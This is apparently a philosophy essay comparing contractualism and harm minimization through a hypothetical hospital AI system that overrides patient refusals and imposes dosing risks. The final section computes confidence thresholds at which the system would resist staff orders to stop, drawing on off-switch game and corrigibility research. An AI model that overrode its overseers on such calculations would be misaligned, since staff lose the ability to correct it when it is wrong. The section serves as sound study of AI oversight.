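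This also helps answer a question Darwall raises about Scanlon's early work on free expression. Scanlon had argued that an autonomous person could not let the state protect him from false beliefs by restricting what people say. Darwall asks why such a person could not accept restrictions that would increase overall utility, or even be a utilitarian. Perhaps he could, on his own behalf, but it would not follow that he could reasonably insist on restrictions for people who want to hear all sides.

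The further reason applies only when both choices are reasonable. By the hospital's table, Ruth's choice is not reasonable, since she accepts an expected harm of 20 to avoid one of 2. But if the system had to approve each patient's reasons before respecting her refusal, it would override many refusals, and the right to refuse would give patients little protection. Scanlon's earlier distinction between *individualized* and *normalized* value offers a way to avoid this problem. The individualized value of a choice depends on one person's values and how well she is likely to choose. Its normalized value is a rough standard for choices of that kind, and moral argument normally uses this standard. The system would then have to determine whether competent people can have sufficient reason to refuse painful treatment at such odds. Many people would say they can, though Scanlon offers no way to calculate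 the answer.

The general right to refuse also does less harm to most patients than Ruth's case suggests. If one patient in a hundred will ever refuse a treatment like hers, the right adds 0.01 × 18 = 0.18 to the average patient's expected harm, equivalent to a little over four hours of severe pain. In return, every patient can count on not being treated by force. Nearly all of the added harm falls on people who refuse. Those with settled reasons for refusing are also the people who most want the right, but someone who refuses in a panic may later wish they had never had it.

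### How much overriding contractualism permits

The most important criticism of Scanlon's account is based on patients who panic. *Scanlon on substantive responsibility* argues that he is right to focus on the value of people's opportunities but measures that value badly. An opportunity's value should depend on the outcomes a person can achieve with it and on how well her dispositions to choose place her to get the good ones and avoid the bad ones. This makes it easier to explain why we should protect people from choices that might harm them, and it also gives a hospital more grounds for overriding refusals. If Ruth's records show that she refuses treatment whenever she is frightened and nearly always regrets it, the opportunity to refuse may be worth less than nothing to her.

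Scanlon concedes part of this. He says we should judge the value of having a choice partly by what people are likely to do with it, and that it is not unreasonable to want protection from one's own mistakes. He also notes that people don't know the individualized values when they assess general principles. A hospital system with thirty years of a patient's records might be able to estimate that patient's values fairly well. The more accurately it can predict how each patient will choose, the harder it is to justify using normalized values on the grounds that the individualized ones are unknown.

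Andrew Williams makes a similar objection on behalf of Curious, the resident who goes to look at the waste because of the warnings. In his version, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more people suffer lung damage if the city gives warnings than if it works in secret, but all those harmed after the warnings heard and ignored them. Since the warnings only make things worse for Curious, she seems able to reject a policy of giving them.

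Rahul Kumar replies that everyone has symbolic reasons not to want officials to hide important information because they have decided that the public can't handle it. In Ruth's case, patients would have a corresponding reason not to want a hospital to overrule them because a machine has predicted they will choose badly. This reason holds even if the prediction is accurate, so it is a better defence of normalized values than ignorance is. But it has to outweigh real injuries, and Kumar's reply leaves open how many would be too many.

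A system could also influence Ruth without forcing her, by making treatment the default or mentioning the risk of death first. The harm-minimizing agent would use whatever presentation made her most likely to agree. In a 2019 lecture, Scanlon considers such "nudges", including enrolling workers in a retirement plan unless they opt out. He notes that unseen influences are always present, but he finds the case for nudges less clear when people strongly disagree and no answer is definitely correct. Ruth's choice between two days of pain and a 20% risk of death is arguably such a case.

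### Four changes to the case

The table below gives the verdicts when some of the facts change. It uses the narrow harm measure, which counts the effects of losing control but not the loss itself, and assumes those effects total less than 18. The contractualist agent gives weight to Ruth's reasons for wanting control.

| Case | Harm minimization | Contractualism |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth is competent | requires treatment | forbids treatment |
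| Her competence is in doubt and the decision can't wait | requires treatment | permits treatment |
| She could infect others, but isolation would prevent it | requires treatment | forbids forced treatment, permits isolation |
| She could infect others, and isolation is impossible | requires treatment | requires treatment |
| She asked in advance to be overridden if she panicked, and she has panicked | requires treatment | permits treatment |
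| She refuses because of a mistaken belief, and there is time to correct it | requires treatment | requires correcting it, forbids treatment if she still refuses |

The harm-minimizing agent gives the same verdict in every row because none of the changes makes treatment the more harmful option.

**Doubtful competence.** Suppose Ruth has a high fever and the staff can't tell whether she understands what she is refusing. Scanlon says that ignorance, lack of time, fear and distress can weaken the connection between what someone chooses and what she values. These conditions reduce the instrumental and representational value of Ruth's choice. If waiting a day would clear her head at little extra risk, a contractualist agent should wait. If the decision is urgent, it may treat her, since a confused patient has strong reason to want protection from a fatal mistake. Suppose a defender of harm minimization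 gives lost control a weight of 30, but only for competent patients. If there is a 60% chance that Ruth is competent, the expected weight is 0.6 × 30 = 18, and the two options are tied.

Some doctors and courts treat consent and refusal differently when a patient is young. Skelton, Forsberg and Black discuss the "concurrent consents" doctrine, under which an adolescent's consent to treatment can be decisive when her refusal is not. The value of choice helps explain this difference. If Ruth were fifteen, the hospital would cause her two days of pain by wrongly relying on her consent, but might let her die by wrongly relying on her refusal.

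Other philosophers think that incompetence alone doesn't justify overriding a refusal. *The Moral Significance of Non-Autonomous Refusals of Medical Treatment* argues that a refusal matters even when the patient lacks the capacity to decide, and proposes a threshold of harm for overriding it. *The Duty Against Paternalism* goes further, arguing that freedom is worth protecting even in children, animals and people who cannot reason well, and that the usual case for overriding those who can't consent is consequentialist. A contractualist agent could accept the first paper's view fairly easily, because even a confused patient has reason not to want strangers to hold her down. But if the agent chose among permitted acts by minimizing harm, it would override every doubtful refusal it was permitted to override. By its own reckoning, it would also cause less harm if it judged more patients incompetent,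 so someone else should probably make that judgment.

**Infecting others.** Suppose that Ruth will infect three relatives if she goes home untreated, and that each will then have a 20% risk of death. The expected harm of letting her go home rises to 80. The hospital could isolate her until she was no longer infectious, which would cause her a harm of 5 and leave her own risk unchanged, for a total of 25. The total for treating her by force is still 2, so the harm-minimizing agent treats her.

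Ruth's relatives can reject a principle that lets her go home and infect them. They also have reason to want control over the dangers they face, and nobody gave them a choice about this one. But isolation protects them as well as treatment does. Once they are safe, the only remaining objections are Ruth's, and the contractualist agent must let her choose between isolation and treatment. If isolation is impossible, the agent must weigh each relative's 20% risk of death against Ruth's two days of pain and her loss of control. Any one of the relatives can then reject a principle that lets her refuse treatment.

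**Consent in advance.** Suppose Ruth knows she panics at the sight of needles, and last year she asked the hospital to treat her even if she refused in a panic. This is the arrangement Oscar wanted, and she has made it only for herself. Scanlon observes that people sometimes gain by restricting their later choices, as he does when he agrees to give lectures he hasn't written. If Ruth is now panicking, the contractualist agent may treat her, and probably must, because she could reject a principle that let the hospital ignore a protection she deliberately arranged. If she has calmly changed her mind, the earlier request no longer protects her from anything, and the agent must respect her refusal.

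A clause in the admission form would not be enough. Scanlon thinks a signature can sometimes bind people who never read what they signed, if they should reasonably have understood it. But when the stakes are high, protecting people sufficiently may require explicit and deliberate consent. He bases this requirement on the need for protection, not on any special power of consent itself. The harm-minimizing agent does not need Ruth's request, because it would have treated her without one.

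Suppose Ruth refuses because she thinks the treatment will leave her unable to walk. The contractualist agent must tell her the truth, because false beliefs make a choice less valuable and this one is easy to correct. If she then agrees, both agents treat her. If she still doesn't believe the doctors, the harm-minimizing agent treats her anyway. That agent would be just as willing to leave a false belief uncorrected if it made her agree.

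It is less obvious that the contractualist agent should respect a refusal that still rests on a mistake. Scanlon says that a false belief does not automatically cancel the effect of a choice, because whether it does also depends on how an exception would burden other people. An exception for every belief that the system considered false would be very broad. Patients often disagree with doctors about their chances, and some patients turn out to be right. A system that could override a refusal on these grounds could also override its operators' refusal to let it continue. People can therefore reject the broad exception while accepting a narrow one for emergencies. If Ruth is about to lose consciousness and is refusing only because she has misread the label on a syringe, the system may treat her and explain afterwards.

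## Imposing small risks on many people

Ruth knew the odds and could decide for herself. Hospitals also impose risks so small that nobody asks the patients, and if enough patients face such a risk, one of them will probably die.

Suppose the hospital system runs a network that treats 1,000,000 patients a year and can adopt a new dosing protocol. The protocol spares each patient a harm of 0.01, or about 15 minutes of severe pain, but gives each a one-in-a-million risk of death. Over a year, it prevents a total harm of 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 and causes one expected death, a harm of 100. The harm-minimizing agent therefore adopts it.

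The two forms of contractualism disagree here as they did over the sedative. An ex ante agent adopts the protocol, since each patient gains 0.01 and bears an expected harm of 100/1,000,000 = 0.0001. Each patient's expected net gain is 0.0099, so any of them could reject a principle that let the hospital keep the old protocol.

An ex post agent refuses, since a patient who dies loses 100, while nobody loses more than 0.01 if the hospital keeps the old protocol. This assumes the bilateral reading, or a counterbalancing reading on which such small harms are irrelevant to a death. If the patients' risks are independent, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies. But even if the agent multiplies the victim's objection by the 63% chance that there will be a victim, it still refuses, because 63 is far more than 0.01.

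Now suppose a genetic test shows that the protocol will kill one patient, Ines, and nobody else. The protocol changes a single setting on every drug pump in the network, so the hospital can't exempt her. The harm-minimizing agent still compares 100 with 10,000 and adopts the protocol. The ex ante contractualist agent now refuses, because Ines expects to lose 99.99 if it is adopted and nobody else would lose more than 0.01 if it isn't.

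The risk doesn't have to fall on one person for the two agents to disagree. If $n$ patients share the risk of one death equally, each of them expects to lose $100/n$ and gain 0.01. Any of them can reject the protocol if her net loss is greater than the 0.01 that other patients would lose without it:

$$\frac{100}{n} - 0.01 > 0.01 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n < 5{,}000$$

| Patients sharing the risk | Expected effect on each of them | Harm minimization | Contractualism, ex ante |
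|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | gains 0.0099 | requires the protocol | requires the protocol |
| 10,000 | breaks even | requires the protocol | requires the protocol |
| 5,000 | loses 0.01 | requires the protocol | permits either |
| 1,000 | loses 0.09 | requires the protocol | forbids the protocol |
| 1 | loses 99.99 | requires the protocol | forbids the protocol |

The expected number of deaths is one in every row. The ex ante agent changes its answer because of who bears the risk.

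### The charge of paralysis

Scanlon had good reason to start with the ex post view. A self-interested person with an equal chance of being anyone might choose a principle that leaves a few people in a terrible position. Scanlon argued in 1982 that those few could still reasonably object, because another principle might leave nobody nearly as badly off.

The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, thinks the ex post view rules out too much. Almost everything people do carries some risk of killing someone, so for almost any principle, somebody would reject it if she knew it would lead to her death. Fried calls this result "moral gridlock", a term she borrows from the economist and philosopher John Broome.

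Driving is the standard example. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Bob benefits all his life from his own and other people's driving, until a driver who has done nothing wrong kills him while he is walking his dog. Ex post, he would have been better off if nobody had been allowed to drive, and no one else would lose as much from a ban as he lost by dying. Elizabeth Ashford examined the ex post view in a 2003 article on how much contractualism demands. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, notes that she took the result to support utilitarianism, which no longer looks too demanding compared with contractualism.

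The paralysis is worst when the alternative is harmless. If the old dosing protocol also occasionally killed a patient, that patient's objection would be as strong as that of someone killed by the new one. On the bilateral reading, the hospital could then use either protocol, even if one killed a hundred times as many people. An ex post agent of this kind would be very strict when doing nothing was safe, but would have no basis for choosing between options that could each kill someone.

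In 1998 Scanlon tried to avoid paralysis by appealing to precautions. He thought a company could build transmission towers to improve television reception, even though some workers would probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's electric shocks, if it took adequate care. He reasoned that the company would only be failing to prevent accidents, whereas leaving Jones where he is withholds aid from someone who needs it. Fried suspects the real difference is that Jones's pain is certain and the workers' injuries are not. She denies that this is a difference in kind, since even a loaded gun may misfire. She also points out that whether a harm counts as certain depends on how people describe it. If a flu vaccine kills one person in a million and ten million people receive it, each recipient faces a tiny risk, but about ten of them will die.

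It is also hard to say when precautions are adequate. Suppose a blood test before each dose would halve the risk of death but cause every patient a harm of 0.001. The tests would cause a total harm of 1,000 and prevent an expected harm of 50. If a patient who dies has an ex post complaint that the hospital skipped the test, the hospital has to run it, along with every further test that would reduce the risk. If she has no complaint because the test wasn't worth the trouble, reaching that conclusion required weighing her death against other people's inconvenience.

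As another repair, *On Ex Ante Contractualism* suggests that ex post contractualists should take into account how likely it is that anyone will suffer the harm. Suppose the hospital system multiplies the victim's objection by the probability that there is a victim. For a group of $n$ patients, it then compares approximately $100n/1{,}000{,}000$ with 0.01, so it may use the protocol on a ward of 100 patients but not on a ward of 101. It could still treat the whole million by approving 10,000 wards one at a time. Such a system would need a further rule about how large a group to consider, and the paralysis would return if that group were everybody.

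### Frick's vaccines

James describes the choice between ex post and ex ante contractualism as a dilemma. The ex post form can't easily justify the risks that most public policy creates, but a fully ex ante form may just recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He chooses the ex ante form and argues that it can allow the adding up of benefits and harms across people that public life requires, but not the kind that makes utilitarianism objectionable.

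The philosopher Johann Frick developed the most detailed version of the ex ante view in a 2015 article. In his main example, which *On Ex Ante Contractualism* sets out, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives every child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others.
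- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but does nothing for 1,000 others, whose names the doctors know.

On the hospital's scale, where a paralysed leg counts as 20, the totals are as follows:

| Vaccine | Expected total harm | Largest expected harm to one child | Worst outcome for any child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 100, almost certainly |
| 3 | 100,000 | 100 | 100 |

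A harm-minimizing agent may use vaccine 2 or vaccine 3. An ex post contractualist agent uses vaccine 1 and paralyses a million children to prevent about a thousand deaths. An ex ante contractualist agent uses vaccine 2. If vaccine 2 is unavailable, it uses vaccine 1, because it can't justify vaccine 3 to the children who would be certain to die.

Frick's argument for vaccine 2 starts with a single child. Suppose her life is worth 10 in full health, 8 with a paralysed leg and 0 if she dies. Vaccine 1 gives her an expected value of 8 and vaccine 2 gives her 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so anyone who cared only about her would choose vaccine 2. The same is true of each of the other 999,999 children. If the doctors choose vaccine 2, but not if they choose vaccine 1, they can tell every child, including those who will die, that they did what was best for that child given what they knew.

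This argument is strong because an ex post contractualist who prefers vaccine 1 has to make a choice for a million children that each child's guardian would refuse. According to *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Scanlon credits an earlier version of Frick's article for his move away from the ex post view. Murphy more cautiously describes Scanlon as open to the change, and cites it as an example of altering the contractualist method to avoid an unacceptable result. Philosophers often revise theories this way, but if contractualism was revised to fit the vaccine case, that case can't also count as independent support for it.

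Fried has the opposite worry about the ex ante view, that it too rarely differs from aggregation. If people don't know how they will fare and the risks are spread evenly, as in the original dosing protocol, the principle that gives each person the best prospects will be roughly the one with the best total outcome. Fried accepts that the ex ante view gives distinctive and attractive results when risks fall unequally, but thinks such cases are rare because we usually don't know how one person's risk differs from another's. That is less true of a hospital system with detailed records on every patient. The more detailed the records, the more often an ex ante contractualist agent using them will depart from harm minimization.

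Some people face a risk without sharing in the benefit. The encyclopedia describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with modern life but lives under a flight path and is killed by debris falling from an aircraft. Even before the accident, he could expect only risk from flying, so he seems able to reject a principle permitting it. But on Frick's version, the agent compares Jeb's prospects with other people's. If Jeb's risk is one in a million, his objection has a strength of 0.0001, and a traveller who would lose more than that from a ban has a stronger one. The encyclopedia suggests a different reply, that Jeb benefits from a general freedom to pursue risky ways of life, including his own. This reply is less secure, because the broader the principle, the more likely it is that everyone can expect to gain from it, and the closer the ex ante view comes to adding up everyone's gains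 and losses.

### Known and unknown victims

Frick's view gives great weight to whether anyone knows who will be harmed. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* tests this with a variant of vaccine 3. Doctors have tested the children and know that the vaccine will fail for exactly 1,000 of them, but the database breaks down before anyone sees the names. Each child now has a 0.1% chance of being one of the 1,000, the same risk as with vaccine 2. Frick must therefore permit this vaccine although he forbids vaccine 3, even though the two cases differ only in whether the database broke down.

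A second example makes the same point with fewer people. A villain has put twenty-six hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot at one box made of ordinary glass and kill Zeta, who is inside it, or shoot at twenty-five boxes made of stronger glass, which will leave the hostages inside disfigured but alive. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 10, each disfigured hostage ends up at 9.5. If the rescuer must choose and can see Zeta, every contractualist will protect her. But suppose the boxes are opaque and any of the hostages could be in the ordinary one. The expected value for each hostage is then

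$$\tfrac{25}{26} \times 10 \approx 9.62$$

if the villain shoots at the ordinary box, and

$$\tfrac{1}{26} \times 10 + \tfrac{25}{26} \times 9.5 \approx 9.52$$

if he shoots at the others. Frick has to let the person in the ordinary box die.

The number of hostages also affects the result. The ex ante view protects the person in the ordinary box when there are twenty hostages but not when there are twenty-two, although each person stands to suffer the same harm. Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating". *On Ex Ante Contractualism* replies that contractualism was meant to rule out just this kind of trade, in which a life is lost to protect others from something much less serious.

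The paper concedes that its objection partly assumes its conclusion. If each hostage would ask the villain to shoot at the ordinary box, it is hard to see whom the rescuer would respect by refusing. The objection is stronger if the rescuer could easily have found out who was in the box. Frick considers a vaccine case in which a very expensive test could identify the children who would die. He thinks doctors may skip the test, because they can tell each child that there are reasonable limits to what they must spend to learn more.

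In the dosing example, suppose everyone knows that exactly one of the million patients has a gene that makes the protocol fatal. If a test could identify her so that the hospital could exempt her, it would be worth having for each patient as long as it caused less harm than the 0.0001 risk it removed, which is equivalent to about nine seconds of severe pain. The harm-minimizing agent would set the same limit.

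But the pumps take only one setting, so the hospital can't exempt her. An ex ante contractualist agent that ran the test would identify Ines and abandon the protocol. Every patient would then lose an expected gain of 0.0099, so before the test each would prefer that the system not run it, even if it were free. A system that can search a million medical records in minutes will often be in this position. Comparing expected harms gives it no reason to look and some reason to avoid looking. Ines could complain that the hospital stayed ignorant so that it could go ahead, but if only expected harms are compared, she has a complaint only after the test has identified her. A designer would have to add a duty to find out and justify it some other way, perhaps on the grounds that patients have reason to want a system that doesn't avoid inconvenient facts about them.

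### Splitting a policy into stages

The verdict about Ines has a deeper problem. Contractualists judge principles, and people can consider a principle long before anyone knows who will be in her position. Suppose that during a patient's lifetime the hospital has a thousand opportunities like the dosing protocol, and that going ahead with each would kill one patient, whom the system can identify just before it acts. A principle of going ahead every time would give each patient an expected gain of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 and an expected harm of 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1. If nobody knows in advance who the thousand will be, everyone has reason to want this principle, and the ex ante contractualist agent would have to act on it even after identifying Ines as the patient who would die.

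To protect Ines, an agent therefore has to apply the test at every stage. James Lenman, whom Fried quotes, argues that a policy that is unacceptable to someone at any one time is plausibly never acceptable. A principle of going ahead even when the victims are known fails because at some point Ines knows it will kill her. The original dosing protocol passes because the system never identifies a victim while it can still save her. The same requirement explains why many people would let ambulances speed but would not forbid a driver to brake for someone in the road. It also rules out the survival lottery and the forced medical experiments, because someone would have to seize a particular person after the draw.

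James instead thinks the main question about the experiments is how much weight people's interest in controlling their own bodies should have when the experiments would save lives, and that the odds of being selected don't settle it. He imagines a two-stage lottery. The first stage decides whether the authorities will execute anyone, which is very unlikely, and the second decides whom. By chance, the second stage has never taken place. There is therefore no victim who could complain ex post, but the people living under the lottery could still object to it.

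Fried objects that judging at every stage makes a general principle depend on when people happen to get information. Suppose Jane agrees that rescuers should save five people rather than one, and later learns that she is the one person. She is the same person with the same values both times. Contractualists who count only her later objection need an argument for doing so, and Fried doesn't think their rule about individual reasons provides one.

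Requiring an agent to judge at every stage can also make it switch options without reducing harm. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* imagines two vaccines, each of which will fail for a different group of 1,000 unknown children. The doctors choose one at random and then learn which children it will fail. The paper argues that they shouldn't switch, because the vaccines are as good as before. But an agent that judges at every stage has to switch, because each of the 1,000 identified children has an objection of 100, while under the other vaccine every child faces an expected harm of only 0.1. Switching doesn't reduce the number of children harmed, and an AI system that keeps receiving new data might face many such choices.

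### When many small risks compete with one large one

In another of Frick's examples, a miner is trapped underground and will die without an expensive rescue. The mine's owners could instead spend the money on safety, which would reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other workers. On the hospital's scale, rescuing the miner prevents a harm of 100, and making the mine safer prevents an expected harm of 100 × 2 = 200, so the harm-minimizing agent would spend the money on safety.

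Frick would rescue the miner. If there were only one other worker, everybody would agree that a certain death matters more than a two-percentage-point reduction in someone's risk. None of the 100 workers has a stronger claim than that one worker would have, so the miner's claim remains the strongest.

Frick thought ex post contractualists would have to let the miner die, because they would treat the two expected deaths as certain. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* disputes this, since the chance that at least two workers would die is only about 60%, and an ex post contractualist need not ignore the other 40%. Its better argument is that many small risks of death, unlike headaches, can combine into a harm that one person suffers. If the owners neglect safety, some particular person may well die, and it won't comfort her that the risk was small when the owners decided.

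Frick accepts that his view goes too far when there are 1,000 workers, because rescuing the miner would then lead to an expected twenty deaths. He thinks contractualism needs a separate principle here, concerned with the overall loss of life. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* replies that an ex post contractualist could also use an outside principle in the vaccine case, and that a theory which relies on outside principles whenever it gives the wrong answer explains very little.

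Scanlon's counterbalancing reading offers a solution within contractualism. If a two-point reduction in the risk of death can partly offset a certain death, any worker can reject the rescue once her companions' reasons add up to 100 points, which takes fifty companions. The ex ante agent would then improve the mine for 51 or more workers, as the harm-minimizing agent would. If such reductions are irrelevant to a certain death, the ex ante agent rescues the miner however many workers there are. The agent therefore still has to judge whether a small reduction in risk is relevant to a certain death.

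In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) examines the same conflict in public health, between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He finds that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many such cases but may not fit all of them, and concludes that it may be only part of an ethics of risk.

Sophia Reibetanz's unexploded mine case shows that a small but certain harm can outweigh a large but uncertain one when harms are compared person by person. A hundred workers are in a field with a hidden mine that will seriously injure exactly one of them. Only Z can disarm it, and she will certainly catch pneumonia if she does. The injury is ten times as bad as pneumonia. If pneumonia counts as 1, each worker has an expected harm of 10/100 = 0.1, which is less than Z's harm of 1, so Z can refuse to help. A harm-minimizing agent would disarm the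 mine, because this prevents a harm of 10 and causes a harm of only 1.

Most people would say that Z should disarm the mine. James suggests treating the case as an easy rescue and not discounting each worker's claim by his specific chance of being the one injured. This gives the right answer, but it doesn't explain why agents may ignore the odds here and not when choosing a vaccine. If they didn't discount the children's objections to vaccine 2, they would again have to choose vaccine 1.

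### Choosing among charities

The think tank Rethink Priorities has applied ex ante contractualism to a practical decision: whether a donor should pay for antimalarial bed nets or for work that slightly reduces the risk of human extinction. Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author argue for the nets in three steps:

1. Contractualists should prevent a few people from suffering grave harms rather than prevent tiny harms to many.
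2. On the ex ante view, the same is true of large and tiny reductions in people's risk of a grave harm.
3. Bed nets reduce some people's risk of death by much more than work against extinction reduces anybody's.

In their example for the second step, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. A helper can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. A harm-minimizing agent would help the 200, because that would prevent an expected two deaths, compared with half a death for Amy. Fischer and his co-author think an ex ante contractualist should probably help Amy. They allow that a large number of slightly weaker claims might take priority over hers, such as those of 1,000 people who each have a 49% chance of dying.

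For the third step, they cite estimates that the chance of an asteroid causing extinction is one in a million and that the largest human-made risk apart from AI is 1 in 30. They add that a donor's efforts might reduce such a risk by only one part in 10,000. Counting future people doesn't change the result much, because any particular future person will probably never exist, so nobody's prospects improve by more than a tiny amount.

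The third step depends on how many people might receive a net. Reducing a 1-in-30 risk of extinction by one part in 10,000 lowers each living person's risk of death by 1 in 300,000. Suppose a donor's nets would save ten lives. If the charity chose recipients at random from a district of 100,000 people, each person's risk would fall by 1 in 10,000, and ex ante contractualism would favor the nets. If it chose them from a region of ten million, the nets would still save ten lives, but each person's risk would fall by only 1 in 1,000,000, and the theory would favor the work against extinction. Fischer and his co-author acknowledge that the number of potential recipients may be very large and the benefit to each fairly small. But this dependence on the number of potential recipients is a serious weakness in a guide to giving, since an ex ante contractualist could strengthen the case for a charity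 by defining the area it serves more narrowly.

Fischer and his co-author also concede that work to prevent extinction caused by AI would come first if the danger to people now alive were high enough and a donor could reduce it enough. They doubt that most people's estimates of the danger are that high. Fates worse than death raise a further difficulty, because reducing one person's risk of fifty years of torture from 0.0002 to 0.0001 might matter more than reducing another's risk of death from 0.2 to 0.1. They suggest that contractualists could dismiss very low probabilities as irrelevant, because it would sound strained to cite them to a child who needed protection from malaria.

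That suggestion would be dangerous in the hospital. If a one-in-a-million risk of death were too small to count, the system could adopt a thousand protocols like the new one and expose each patient to about a one-in-a-thousand risk without counting any of it. James makes a related point about driving. The risk of killing someone on one trip to the shops may be too small for a driver to consider, but a regulator who can see the pattern over thousands of trips may have to consider it. A system that controls doses for a million patients is in the regulator's position, so it may have to count these small risks too.

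### A rule for an agent that must act

An agent has to decide before it knows what will happen, which is a strong practical reason to prefer the ex ante form. James observes that, on the ex post view, an agent can rely on the evidence it has, but whether it acted rightly depends on the facts. If the hospital adopted the dosing protocol, there would be a victim whose death counted against the decision only if a patient actually died. The system can't know this when it chooses a protocol, so it can only guess at the outcome, which leads back to probabilities, or refuse whenever a death is possible, which leads to paralysis.

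The ex ante view gives the hospital system a procedure it could follow:

1. Find out who is at risk, as far as a duty to investigate requires.
2. For each policy, estimate every patient's expected harm, including the combined effect of policies already in place.
3. Reject a policy if it gives some patient a stronger objection than anyone would have to an alternative.
4. Repeat the comparison when new information arrives, for as long as it is still possible to protect the people affected.

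The comparison in step 3 uses the same estimates that a harm-minimizing agent uses and is just as easy to compute. The other steps require judgment. The view doesn't settle how hard the system must look, and step 4 may replace one victim with another. A designer could forbid switches that exchange one group of victims for an equally large group, but Ines's case shows that the system must sometimes stop when it learns a victim's name. Step 3 also doesn't resolve the cases of the miners and the unexploded mine unless the designer decides when small risks may add up. The harm-minimizing agent has none of these difficulties, but it adopts the protocol that will kill Ines.

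*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. If the dosing protocol was in a patient's interest when she received it, the hospital can justify what it did to her even though she died, and her family seems to have no further claim. Patients might all want the hospital to insure them, since a small contribution from each would support the families of those who die. But compensation would then be a benefit that patients had chosen to pay for, and a family might reasonably think the hospital owed them something even without such an arrangement.

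## Resisting correction to prevent harm

Both agents use their own risk estimates to choose a dosing protocol. The staff may trust those estimates less than the system does.

Suppose the hospital system has raised the oxygen pressure on a ward where four patients share one supply. If its reading of their condition is right, the higher pressure will save the life of one patient, Karim, and won't affect the other three. If its reading is wrong, the pressure will kill those three, and Karim was never in danger. The staff think the reading is wrong and order the system to stop.

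Let $q$ be the probability, by the system's own estimate, that it is right. Continuing averts a harm of 100 if it is right and causes a harm of 300 if it is wrong, so a harm-minimizing agent resists the order whenever

$$100q > 300(1-q) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > 0.75$$

Other harms from resisting raise the threshold. If the staff's loss of trust counted as a harm of 40, the system would resist only when $q$ was above 0.85.

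The order itself is evidence, so $q$ has to reflect it. Suppose the staff give such an order in 80% of the cases where the system is wrong and in 20% of those where it is right. A system that was 90% confident before the order should be only about 69% confident after it, and should stop. A system that was 95% confident would still be about 83% confident, and would resist.

### When uncertainty makes deference worthwhile

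Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine gains by leaving a decision to a person. In their model, a robot's goal is to get a human as much utility as possible. It is considering an action worth $U$ to her, but it doesn't know $U$ and she does. It has three options:

- It can act at once without giving her a chance to intervene, which yields $U$.
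- It can propose the action and wait. She then either allows it, which yields $U$, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows an action worth $U$, the robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

A rational human allows the action unless $U$ is negative. On the ward, $U$ is 100 with probability $q$ and −300 otherwise. At $q = 0.9$, the expected value is 90 for leaving the decision to staff who know the truth and 60 for continuing regardless, so $\Delta$ is 30. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative when the human is rational, and that it is positive as long as the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They compare this to the standard decision theory result that free information never makes a decision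 worse on average.

Real staff make mistakes. The table gives the expected harm the system prevents, minus the harm it causes, both when it continues regardless and when it leaves the decision to the staff.

| Chance that the system is right | Continues regardless | Defers to staff who never err | Defers to staff who err one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 80 | 52 |
| 90% | 60 | 90 | 66 |
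| 95% | 80 | 95 | 73 |
| 99% | 96 | 99 | 79 |

If staff can make mistakes, continuing regardless becomes the better option once the system is more than about 92% confident before it hears from them. A robot that is certain of $U$ has no reason to defer to anyone who might be mistaken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. If the human's response were unrelated to $U$, waiting could never be better than both acting and switching off, because a random shutdown provides no information about $U$.

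*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model of human error. When the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain. However, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot too unsure of what people want will have a strong incentive to defer but will be too inefficient to be useful.

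### When the reason to defer disappears

The harm-minimizing agent in the hospital is uncertain about facts but not about values, because its designers fixed the harm table in advance. It will therefore defer to staff who may know something about a patient that it doesn't, but not to staff who disagree with its table. Suppose it is about to treat Ruth against her will, and the staff tell it to stop because they think people should decide such things for themselves. They know nothing about her infection that it doesn't, so it has no reason to change its harm totals, which are 20 for sending her home and, for treating her, 2 plus any further harm that forced treatment causes.

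*The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the same distinction. If an agent treats its goal as settled, human intervention can only interfere with that goal. But an agent gains by preserving people's ability to correct it if it has well-founded uncertainty about its goal and correctly regards people as the source of that goal.

A designer could give the harm-minimizing agent this second kind of uncertainty. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that lost control is a harm of 30 and a 60% chance that it is no harm. Overriding Ruth then has an expected harm of 2 + 12 = 14, which is still less than 20. If the staff are four times as likely to object when lost control is a harm as when it is not, their order raises the 40% to about 73% and the expected harm to about 24, so the agent does not override her. But the agent has to be trying to minimize harm as people would measure it, whatever that measure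 turns out to be. *Corrigibility Transformation* notes that the off-switch result presupposes an AI already trying to optimize a human's utility, and calls achieving this a difficult open problem.

The system also becomes less uncertain as it learns what people value, so its incentive to defer shrinks towards zero. If it regards people as fallible, it may prefer to act alone. *The Veto Variable* cites a result by Milli and colleagues that obedience and value trade off. When people are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions. This is reassuring if the agent has inferred those preferences correctly, but the staff most need the off switch when it has inferred them incorrectly.

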